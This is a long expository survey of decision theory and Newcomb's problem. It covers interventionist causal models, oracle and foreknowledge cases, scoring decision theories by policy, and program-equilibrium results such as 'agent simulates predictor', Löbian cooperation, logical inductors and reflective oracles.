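Schwarz raises three objections to Meek and Glymour in a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. One is that the required intervention may not exist. Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines her act, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time because it reads dispositions imperfectly. All the chance in this model is in the equation for the prediction and none is in the equation for the act, so no event could serve as I. The agent still faces a decision, just as a robot does when it runs a deterministic program. A decision theory that required an uncaused element in every choice would not apply to either of them.

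Suppose instead that the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, and that the errors come from random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles. A fluctuation is then an independent source of variation in the act, which makes it an intervention in the technical sense, but the agent doesn't control it. If she conditions on it, she is evaluating an involuntary movement instead of a choice. The random slips in Eells's argument were also of this kind. They weren't evidence about the prediction because nothing about the agent's character produced them, and for the same reason they weren't her choices.

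Both objections are about *conditioning* on an intervention. The operation do(D = 1) doesn't require an intervention event to condition on, since a modeller can replace any equation, including one without a chance term. As Stern points out, Pr(P | do(D)) isn't a true conditional probability, though it is written like one. Someone who uses it doesn't need a variable I, but she gives up the idea that EDT and CDT share a rule. She also has to explain why a model in which the act has no causes is a good guide for an agent whose act has causes.

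Saying that the agent sets her decision or her policy instead doesn't help, because these also have causes, such as her upbringing or the books she has read. A model may make their equations deterministic too.

### When an intervention is evidence

Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, applies even to an agent who can intervene. Return to the smoking case, in which smoking is harmless but a common cause produces both the habit and cancer. Let I = 1 be an intervention to abstain, and let O = 1 mean that the agent stays healthy. She is certain that I has no effect on O. But she doesn't know the chances, and divides her credence between two hypotheses:

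| Hypothesis | Chance of I = 1 | Chance of O = 1 | Her credence at first | Her credence given I = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| H₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under each hypothesis, I and O are independent. The steps are:

1. At first, her probability of staying healthy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Her probability of I = 1 is also 0.5.
2. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in H₁ given I = 1 is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9.
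3. Her probability of staying healthy given I = 1 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she doesn't intervene to abstain, the same calculation gives 0.18. She would therefore abstain for her health, although she is certain that abstaining doesn't improve it. Cheryl made the same mistake about her banana, except that her act was evidence about a potassium deficiency, whereas here the intervention is evidence about which causal model is true.

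Stern's repair, in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), is to evaluate each option separately within each causal model and then average the results, using the agent's credences in the models as they stand before she chooses. Let K be a causal model and V(O) the value of an outcome:

EU(d) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_O Cr(O | do(d), K) × V(O)

In the example, the weights on H₁ and H₂ stay at 0.5, so the probability of good health is 0.5 whichever option she takes. Stern adapted the formula from David Lewis's version of CDT, which averages over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts.

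Schwarz at first thought that this repair made interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have two models, one in which the large box is certainly full and one in which it is certainly empty. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each model, even if she conditions on her act rather than intervening on it, so the average across the models must also favour taking both. The result is roughly the CDT that Lewis and Skyrms proposed around 1980, with causal models as the hypotheses.

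In *IDT again*, Schwarz explains that a conversation with Stern changed his mind. Causal models normally can't contain an arrow that makes no difference to any probability, and the arrow from the prediction to the box makes none if the box is certainly full. The usual rules therefore allow only one model of Newcomb's problem, with the predictor's accuracy built into it, so averaging over models changes nothing. The agent also can't treat her decision as an independent source of chance, because she is confident that the predictor foresaw it. So even Stern's theory seems to recommend taking one box. Schwarz thinks this means acting on a spurious correlation, and he became more doubtful that causal models are useful in decision theory.

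In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue Meek and Glymour's original rule. In the smoking example, the intervention was evidence for H₁ only because its chance differed between the two hypotheses. If I = 1 had a chance of 0.5 under both, learning that I = 1 would favour neither, and the probability of good health would stay at 0.5. Stern proves that this holds generally and considers two principles that would guarantee it. Under Chance Transparency, an agent who makes a genuine choice is certain of the chance of each option. Under Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance.

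Stern doesn't claim that either principle is true. He says that if Chance Indifference is naive, interventionists will have a new argument against CDT's recommendations. The boxes give some reason to suspect it is naive, since a predictor could hardly be right 99% of the time unless most people were already strongly inclined one way or the other.

### Agents who already know something about the outcome

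In the transparent problem, the agent can update on what she sees and then suppose that she takes one box or both, or she can suppose the act first and then update. The order makes no difference if the act has no effect on the prediction. But if the graph has a path from the variable she sets to the prediction, her choice affects the contents of the box, and the order can change the advice. Philosophers have mostly debated the question of order using examples about oracles.

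In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow describes two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of them, and your choice won't affect who opens which present. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the present with the sticker will be the one with the toy.

Before the oracle spoke, there were four equally likely possibilities. Now there are two. Either you have the toy and put the sticker on your own present, or your sister has the toy and you put the sticker on hers. Under CDT, you first update on what the oracle said, which gives each of these a probability of one half, and then consider the effect of moving the sticker. Moving it wouldn't change who has the toy, so your chance of having it is one half either way. Under Hitchcock's rule, you first suppose that you put the sticker on a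 particular present, and then update on what the oracle said. The toy is then certainly yours if you put the sticker on your present, and certainly your sister's if you put it on hers, so you must put it on your own.

Gallow sides with CDT. Suppose your sister, not you, had the sticker and would pay $90 to put it on her present. If you could see inside the boxes, you would know she was wasting her money, whichever of you had the toy.

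Gallow also uses the case against Meek and Glymour's claim that EDT and CDT disagree only about whether acts are interventions. Even if placing the sticker is a perfectly free intervention, it is still good news about the toy, given what the oracle said. EDT and CDT therefore disagree about the sticker even when they agree that the choice is an intervention. This seems decisive against the claim, though Gallow accepts that it can hold for agents who lack evidence like the oracle's statement.

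Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, also thinks Hitchcock's rule can go wrong. In an example from Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door. Your crystal ball shows your door broken tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, but you would hurt your foot. If you do, your kick explains the broken door, and the chance that the burglar is coming to your house is only 1 in 1,000. If you don't, the chance is much higher. Conditioning on the broken door therefore favours kicking it down, even though this does nothing to stop the burglar.

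Stern treats the evidence as an intervention too. You suppose that something unconnected with you or the burglar breaks the door. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether you kick or not, so you should not kick. He admits that this isn't what the crystal ball showed. He justifies this by arguing that a choice is genuine only if it gives the agent no evidence about anything she already takes as settled, an idea he finds in Frank Ramsey's work.

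Gallow objects with a simpler choice. You can take $1 or $100, and the oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you hold that outcome fixed, as though something other than your choice had caused it, you end up $100 richer whichever you take, so Stern's rule permits you to take the $1. Stern replies that if you are certain the prophecy is true because of the choice you are making, you have no genuine choice, and it doesn't matter what you do. This reply is consistent, but his theory then gives no advice in a case where the right answer is obvious.

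Stern and Gallow also disagree about a smoker who learns from the oracle that her lungs will turn black. In this story smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. Stern thinks she should enjoy her cigarette, since her lungs will blacken no matter what she does. Gallow answers that she knows they will blacken, but not that they will blacken *no matter what she does*, and that if nothing else is likely to blacken them, the cigarettes will be what kills her.

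The same distinction explains why two methods gave opposite advice to an agent who sees a full box in the loop model. Hitchcock's and Stern's rules both keep the box full while she compares her acts, so they recommend taking both boxes. CDT's order compares what each act would have brought about, so it recommends leaving the thousand if she is sure she will leave it. Without an arrow from act to prediction, all three rules recommend taking both boxes.

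### Choosing a decision theory for everyone

Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, from June 2026, considers a variable further back, the decision theory that an agent follows. Call it T, and keep D for the act. The equations for Newcomb's problem are:

- G, the agent's background traits, such as age and education, depends only on chance.
- T depends on G and chance.
- M, the agent's own model of her situation, depends on G, T and chance.
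- P depends on G, T and chance.
- D depends on G, T, M and chance.
- The payoff is $1,000 if D = 2, plus $1,000,000 if P = 1.

The graph has no arrow from D to P. The most important arrow runs from T to P. It belongs in the graph if the predictor can detect things that a person's decision theory affects, such as her eye movements, body language or brain activity. If the predictor uses only traits that her decision theory doesn't affect, such as her age, the graph should omit this arrow.

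Sjölander complains that philosophers often call one decision theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. The paper proposes scoring a theory by the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker gave everyone that theory, perhaps through education. This score is the expected payoff under do(T = t).

If agents model their situation accurately, CDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a "two boxes" prediction when the policy-maker gives everyone CDT instead of EDT. CDT earns each agent an extra $1,000 from the small box but loses her an average of $1,000,000 × Δ from the large one. CDT therefore scores higher if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does if it is above. If the predictor adjusts fully and stays 99% accurate, Δ is 0.98 and EDT is ahead by $979,000. If the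 predictor doesn't adjust at all, Δ is zero and CDT is ahead by $1,000.

Δ can't be determined from the predictor's record. Its predictions may match people's acts because it detects their decision theories, or because the background traits it uses also influence what people do. In the second case, teaching everyone EDT would not change what is in the boxes. To measure Δ, an experimenter would have to assign decision theories at random and see whether the predictions changed. MacDermott and colleagues described the same kind of experiment for policies.

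Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act that would be best for her in particular, whereas CDT uses the average effect in the population. It gets the highest possible score if agents' models are accurate and a theory affects the payoff only through the act. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from T to P violates the second condition. Like CDT, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes there, and the two theories score the same if the predictor treats their followers alike.

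A theory that prescribes randomising can do better than any of these. The best probability of taking both boxes is the one at which a small increase raises the probability of the prediction "two boxes" by a thousandth of that increase. For a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority, this gives the mixture Neal found, which gains eight cents.

Sjölander's measure applies equally to every theory, but it isn't neutral between one-boxers and two-boxers, because it scores the result of setting T before the prediction. Defenders of CDT agree that turning people into one-boxers at that stage would make them richer. Their claim is about someone already standing in front of the boxes. The measure shows which theory a policy-maker should teach, but it can guide the person at the boxes only if choosing an act also sets T.

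### Recommendations by model and variable

The table below shows the result of intervening on each variable in the plain problem, with a 99% accurate predictor. Taking one box is the better choice when a path of arrows leads, or may lead, from the variable the agent sets to the prediction, and the effect along that path is large enough to outweigh the $1,000.

| Model | What the agent sets | Result | Assumption responsible |
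|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | act | one box | The act affects the earlier prediction. |
| Loop | policy | one box | The policy affects the prediction through the act. |
| Common cause: unknown factor (Eells) | act | both boxes | The act comes too late to affect the prediction. |
| Common cause: unknown factor (Eells) | decision | both boxes | The factor behind the decision affects the prediction, but the decision doesn't. |
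| Common cause: decision (Spohn's full graph) | act | both boxes | The agent can change her act without changing her decision. |
| Common cause: decision (Spohn's full graph) | decision | one box | She decides before the prediction, and her act follows. |
| Spohn's graph without the decision | act | one box | The arrow from act to prediction stands in for the missing decision. |
| Common cause: policy | act | both boxes | Setting the act leaves the policy, which the predictor studied, as it was. |
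| Common cause: policy | policy | one box | The predictor's rule responds to the policy. |
| Common cause: decision theory (Sjölander) | decision theory | one box if Δ is above 0.001, otherwise both | The predictor can detect the theory, or it can't. |
| Unrolled: simulated run and real run | one run, without knowing which | one box | She may be the simulation, and she cares about the real agent's money. |
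| Unrolled: simulated run and real run | the real run, knowing that it is real | both boxes | The simulated run is already over. |
| Unrolled: simulated run and real run | policy | one box | Both runs follow the same policy. |

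## When the agent can compute the predictor's output

An agent who can't see into the large box may still be able to work out what is in it. If the predictor is a program and she has its source code, she can run it before she chooses. The prediction can then affect her act, as in the transparent problem. If the predictor also has her source code, each can try to compute the other's output.

### Why the programs can't simply run each other

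If the agent and the predictor each start by running the other, neither ever returns an answer, as with the twins' programs that simulated each other forever. Stopping at some depth ends the chain, but a guess has to replace the next simulation. Random stopping works best when each program samples the other only once. Cooper and colleagues observe that a program typically can't take several independent samples without bringing back the halting problem, so it can't estimate the other's probabilities this way.

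A cleverer method of prediction wouldn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a program could always correctly predict what any other program will do. Then someone could write a contradicting agent that runs this program on herself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so no such program can exist.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) makes the same point with two programs that play matching pennies and know each other's code. If the second program foresees that the first will play heads, it plays tails, but then the first foresees that and plays tails too. A "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops, doesn't help, because it lets a program predict ordinary programs but not other programs that use the device. The economist Ken Binmore had concluded in 1987 that a machine might predict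 its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game itself.

The two main solutions are for a program to prove things about the other program without running it, or to consult a device that sometimes answers at random.

### Proof instead of simulation

A program for the twin prisoner's dilemma can search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs always halt, because each search is finite, and they cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough.

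The reason is Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate.

In Newcomb's problem the results are less happy. In April 2010 Gary Drescher described a case now known as "agent simulates predictor", which he distilled from prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had been discussing. The agent follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The predictor has much less power. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much she can compute. Then:

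1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The prediction now has probability 1 for her, and supposing that she takes one box or both doesn't change that.
3. She therefore treats the contents of the large box as fixed and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.
4. The predictor can work out steps 1 to 3 from what it knows about her, so it predicts two boxes and leaves the large box empty.

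She gets $1,000, as her simulation correctly predicted. An agent without the computing power to run the simulation might have got $1,000,000.

An updateless agent fails here even though she leaves the thousand in the transparent problem. In the transparent problem she knows the box is full because she looks, and she can choose her policy without using what she sees. Here she knows it by calculation, and an agent who ignores her observations still uses the results of her own calculations, which she needs to evaluate any policy.

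This predictor's output follows from how the agent decides. A predictor of the same kind would fill the box for an agent whose method predictably led her to take only that box. This answers an early objection that the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, since nothing the agent thinks will change its output.

### Who can prove what about whom

Vladimir Slepnev turned Drescher's story into a precise problem in 2011. The agent examines every proof up to length M and takes the act for which she has proved the highest payoff. The predictor examines proofs only up to a much smaller length N, but it has the extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

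The predictor can reason that the agent, who has time to simulate it, will prove that the large box contains a specific amount X. She will then have proofs that taking one box pays X and that taking both pays X + $1,000. If she still takes one box, she must also have proved that doing so pays more than X + $1,000. But then her system would have proved two different payoffs for an act she actually takes, so it would be inconsistent, which the axiom rules out. The predictor concludes that she will take both boxes, and leaves the large one empty.

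In this version the agent has more time and the predictor has stronger axioms. In a later pair of examples, the two programs exchange proof systems. The systems are Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the stronger standard axioms for set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove that either system is sound.

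In both examples, the agent first looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. She takes the act named in the first proof she finds.

**The agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA.** The agent searches proofs up to a large length N. The predictor keeps searching until it proves what she will do, and fills the box if it proves she will take only one box.

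1. If she takes one box, PA can prove it, because her run is finite and PA can check a finite run step by step.
2. If PA proves that she takes one box, then she does, because PA is sound. ZFC knows this.
3. So ZFC has a short proof that she takes one box if and only if the predictor fills it.
4. It follows in ZFC that one box pays $1,000,000 and that both boxes pay $1,000.
5. She can't find a proof that anything pays $1,001,000. If she found one, she would take the act it named and receive some other amount, and ZFC would be inconsistent. The same argument rules out a proof that both boxes pay $1,000,000.
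6. The first proof she finds is therefore that one box pays $1,000,000. She takes it, and the box is full.

**The agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC.** The length limit N now applies to the predictor, and the agent can search far enough to check everything the predictor does.

1. If the predictor fills the box, PA can prove that it does, so the agent finds a proof that both boxes pay $1,001,000. She takes both.
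2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA can prove that too. The best payoff she can then prove is $1,000 for both boxes, so she again takes both.
3. These steps are short in ZFC. The predictor therefore proves that she takes both boxes, and leaves the large one empty.

| | Agent uses ZFC, predictor uses PA | Agent uses PA, predictor uses ZFC |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent proves first | the box is full if and only if she takes one | what is in the box |
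| Who can search further | predictor | agent |
| Act | one box | both boxes |
| Winnings | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent with ZFC wins partly because she trusts the predictor's reasoning, since she needs the soundness of PA for step 2. But the examples also swap the search limits, and she wins partly because she can't compute the prediction within hers. If she had proved within her limit that the box was full, she would also have had a proof that taking both boxes paid $1,001,000, and would have taken both.

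The two agents in effect draw different causal graphs. The agent with ZFC keeps the arrow from her output to the prediction, though it represents a logical implication rather than a causal effect of her act. The agent with PA has calculated the prediction, so the only arrow between P and D in her graph runs from P to D. Her evidence about one-boxing is flawed, even if one could defend her two-boxing on the grounds that she has no proof that the predictor's system is reliable. She can prove that taking one box would pay $0 only because the predictor foresaw that she wouldn't do it.

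### Deciding before the predictor runs out of time

If too much calculation is the problem, an agent could choose early and leave the rest of her computing power unused. In a related puzzle, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes that she will take both boxes if she hasn't finished by then, so she has to decide how long to think as well as what to do.

Whether the agent can find a proof about her payoff in time depends on how the predictor's code specifies N. If N is a large number with no pattern, writing it down takes about log₂ N bits. The proof has to quote the predictor's code, so it is longer than that. If she searches by trying every possibility, she has to check more than N candidates, and by then the predictor has given up. For an N of about a million, she has to check at least the million or so 20-bit strings. But if N is enormous and has a short description, such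 as a tower of exponents, the proof can be short enough for her to find in time.

The decision theorist Abram Demski, writing as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a more general method. It uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and whose probabilities improve the longer it runs. Let n be the total time available:

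1. Run the inductor for a much shorter time f(n), for example log n.
2. Use these early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an act.
3. Run the inductor for the full time n and apply the policy.

Suppose the predictor can compute for a time g(n), which is less than n but much more than f(n). It can then reproduce the agent's choice of policy. When she chooses, she doesn't yet know the prediction, and her early probabilities still link it to her policy, so she picks a policy of taking one box. Later she can calculate exactly what the predictor did, but her policy is to leave the thousand anyway.

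The exact policy depends on the predictor's rule. If it fills the box whenever it thinks she is at least 95% likely to take one box, her best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns her almost $1,000,050. If it puts in an amount proportional to that probability, she should always take one box.

The causal model for this case is an unrolled graph in which the agent chooses her policy at an early step. Arrows run from the policy to both the prediction and the act. There may also be a path from the prediction through her later beliefs to the act, but if her policy is always to take one box, those beliefs don't change what she does.

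Choosing f is difficult. According to abramdemski, the method is a "dirty trick" that works only if the early beliefs are sensible but don't yet include the information the agent needs to ignore. With f(n) = ln n, an agent with a million steps would choose her policy at about step 14. The guarantees hold only in the limit as n grows, and a slower-growing f delays them.

Richard Ngo later asked whether an intermediate stage of reasoning could choose how to use the final one. Martín Soto replied that adding stages keeps the same trade-off, because the agent may still make that choice before it has learned enough or after it has learned too much. Nobody can say in general which information the agent should have before choosing without already having thought about that information. Soto seems right. The method replaces the problem of choosing an act with the problem of choosing when to stop reasoning,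 and Newcomb's problem doesn't specify a stopping time.

Some problems defeat the method whatever f is. In "Troll Bridge", staying put pays 5 and crossing a bridge pays 10, but a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of 0, if the agent crosses only because she is exploring. (She has to try random policies now and then to learn what they do.) The argument runs:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays 0.
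2. Then she won't cross unless she is exploring.
3. So if she does cross, she is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay 0.

The agent can follow this argument, so she can prove "if it is provable that crossing pays 0, then crossing pays 0". By Löb's theorem, she can then prove that crossing pays 0, so she never crosses on purpose. The same theorem let two programs cooperate, but here it supports a belief that is true only because she holds it. abramdemski sketches the argument, and Paul Christiano doubted in a reply that it works.

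### Can a weaker predictor be accurate?

Vanessa Kosoy objected to the set-up of "agent simulates predictor" in a discussion with Demski. An agent with far more computing power than the predictor can work out the prediction and do the opposite, so we can't simply assume that the predictor will be right. Kosoy also asks how the agent could know that the predictor is accurate. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many such predictors, and would then also learn that the large box tends to be full when the agent takes only one box.

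Demski replied that the agent *could* contradict the predictor but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. This is a fair reply for Drescher's agent, who is easy to predict because she takes both boxes whatever she calculates. But it implies that the predictor's accuracy depends on the agent's program as well as its own. A predictor can be right about every agent who ignores its output and still be wrong every time about a stronger agent who contradicts it. Calling a predictor 99% accurate therefore restricts which agents it might face.

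Kosoy suggested a repeated version that makes the restriction explicit. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate her. It succeeds if she runs only calculations that it has enough computing power to copy. Otherwise, its prediction can default to "two boxes". The agent can then learn that the large box will be full if she avoids calculations the predictor can't copy and takes one box. If she can't exploit the predictor, that is the best she can do, so she ends up taking one box.

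This requires her to believe that running a program can have effects besides returning an answer. In the graph, the amount she computes becomes a separate variable with an arrow to the prediction. This arrow is more natural than the one from the act, because in each round the predictor actually responds to how hard she is to simulate.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues take the other way out and keep perfect mutual prediction, at the price of an imaginary device. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the chance that program M returns 1 greater than p?" The program M may itself consult the oracle. The rules are:

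- If the chance is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the chance is less than p, it answers no.
- If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

Separate calls are independent, even when the question is the same. The definition covers programs that halt with probability 1, and an extended version covers programs that may run forever.

Suppose the predictor queries the oracle on whether the agent's chance of taking one box is greater than one half, and fills the box if the answer is yes. The contradicting agent makes the same query about herself, then takes both boxes if the answer is yes and one box if it is no. Neither program runs the other, so both halt.

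Let y be the probability that the oracle answers yes. She takes one box when it answers no, so her chance of taking one is 1 − y. There are three possibilities:

- If 1 − y is greater than one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then y = 1 and her chance is 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − y is less than one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then y = 0 and her chance is 1, also a contradiction.
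- If 1 − y is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, and y = 1/2 fits.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer her question at random, with even odds. This is the same half-and-half solution that the loop model gave when it used probabilities instead of definite acts, but the oracle also specifies what happens on each occasion. The predictor and the agent call the oracle separately, so all four combinations of act and prediction are equally likely, and the predictor is right half the time. If she looked into the box instead of asking the oracle, the predictor would be wrong every time.

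The four agents of the loop model now fare as follows, if each uses her own call to the oracle:

| Agent's response | Probability that the oracle answers yes | Average winnings | How often the predictor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 1 | $1,000,000 | always |
| Always both boxes | 0 | $1,000 | always |
| Match the oracle's answer | 1, 0 or 1/2 | $1,000,000, $1,000 or $500,500 | always, always or half the time |
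| Contradict the oracle's answer | 1/2 | $500,500 | half the time |

An agent who reruns the predictor's program makes a new call to the oracle. Because the oracle's answers are random, she learns what the predictor was likely to output, but not its actual output unless the answer is certain. The arrow from P to D is gone, and both variables depend on y instead.

### From oracles to equilibria

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions as well as predictions. Fallenstein and colleagues show this for a CDT agent who has two acts, 0 and 1. Her utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and u(0) and u(1) are her expected utilities when her program's output is replaced by each act. She writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. If the answer is yes, she takes act 1. Otherwise she takes act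 0.

In the example, act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15. If $20 has a utility of 1, the probability is (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. The agent calls the oracle once and doesn't simulate anyone.

In Newcomb's problem, let act 1 be taking both boxes. Replacing the agent's output doesn't change the predictor's question about her program, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever answer the predictor got from the oracle. If $1,001,000 counts as a utility of 1, the probability is about 0.5005, so the oracle answers yes. Even with perfect mutual prediction, the CDT agent still takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the large one empty.

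When several such agents share a world, each agent's best action depends on the oracle's answers about the others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to the agents' questions satisfy its rules. For every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. In matching pennies, every such oracle leads both players to choose heads half the time.

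The proof that reflective oracles exist is another fixed-point argument. It takes any proposed probabilities for the oracle's answers, works out how every program would behave given those probabilities, and corrects them to fit that behaviour. Probabilities that need no correction define a reflective oracle. The theorem that guarantees they exist requires any mixture of two acceptable corrections to be acceptable too, so the oracle must be allowed to randomise when the probability it is asked about is exactly p.

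The theorem about equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents play. The coordination game that had three ratifiable policies, where matching on the first action pays 2 and matching on the second pays 1, also has three equilibria. There are therefore at least three kinds of reflective oracle:

| What the oracle makes each player do | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Always choose the first action | 2 |
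| Always choose the second action | 1 |
| Choose the first action with probability 1/3 | 2/3 |

The programs and the payoffs are the same in each row. Only the oracle differs.

### Could anything play the oracle's part?

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on the oracle's probability for each answer, though the program can never signal that it has finished. Earlier work proved this for programs with two possible outputs, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to programs with any finite number. Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, because the definition leaves some freedom in how an oracle treats programs that never halt,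 and its answers about those programs can encode almost anything.

Wyeth and colleagues apply the oracle to an old problem about learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to what the others really do. But what the others do depends on their own beliefs, and for a long time nobody could find a large set of strategies that contained the best responses to beliefs about that same set. The strategies that programs can carry out with one reflective oracle form such a set, which includes every computable strategy. The players needn't know one another's strategies in advance.

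This makes the equilibria look less arbitrary, since players can reach one by learning. But the agreement on chances in matching pennies is fragile, because a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if the payoffs change by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range, exact ties almost never occur and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the values exactly equal. So the oracle both reports what the players will do and helps create the ties that make its reports consistent.

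Their largest assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. They find this hard to justify for people in general, but think it more reasonable for a single agent who is predicting herself, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents who do predict themselves. An ordinary learner has beliefs about how the world will respond to her acts, but these agents have beliefs about a "universe" that includes them, so they assign probabilities to their own acts as well as their observations. An act can then be evidence about other agents who work similarly, and the agents choose as EDT recommends. They cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, whereas the CDT agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect under every reflective oracle, because mutual defection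 is the game's only equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues give agents a reason to expect that they are alike, rather than just stipulating it. Their agents start by assigning higher probability to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can be used for both. So before observing anything, an agent already expects some connection between her own policy and her surroundings. This is a common-cause model in which the agent infers the common cause, a shared piece of program, from her preference for simplicity. She can learn only from experience whether that inference is right for a particular predictor.

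### The oracle as a common cause

A reflective oracle removes the loop from each play of the game. The agent's program determines which question the predictor asks the oracle, the oracle fixes the probability y of a yes, and separate calls then produce the prediction and any answer the agent receives. In this graph, setting the act does not change y, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Setting the program does change the question, and the oracle already has an answer for every possible program. Replacing a program that takes both boxes with one that takes only the large box therefore changes y from 0 to 1 and the winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000.

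For these two programs, the common cause is the policy, as in the mechanised graphs, and the oracle only reports it. For the matching agent, the oracle also selects the value of y, because her program is compatible with y = 1, y = 0 and y = 1/2, and nothing about her or the predictor favours one of them. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as a device that "selects a commonly-known fixed point", and the selection is worth up to $999,000 to her.

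The oracle's choice among solutions is an unexplained common cause. In Eells's graph the common cause was something like a temperament, and in Spohn's it was a decision, so a modeller could at least say where in the agent to look for it. The oracle's choice isn't located in the agent, the predictor or the boxes. If the agent and predictor really do consult one source, such as a convention they grew up with, the modeller can give that source a variable and ask how it came to favour one solution. If they don't, then by giving both the same oracle, the model assumes the agreement between them that it was supposed to explain.
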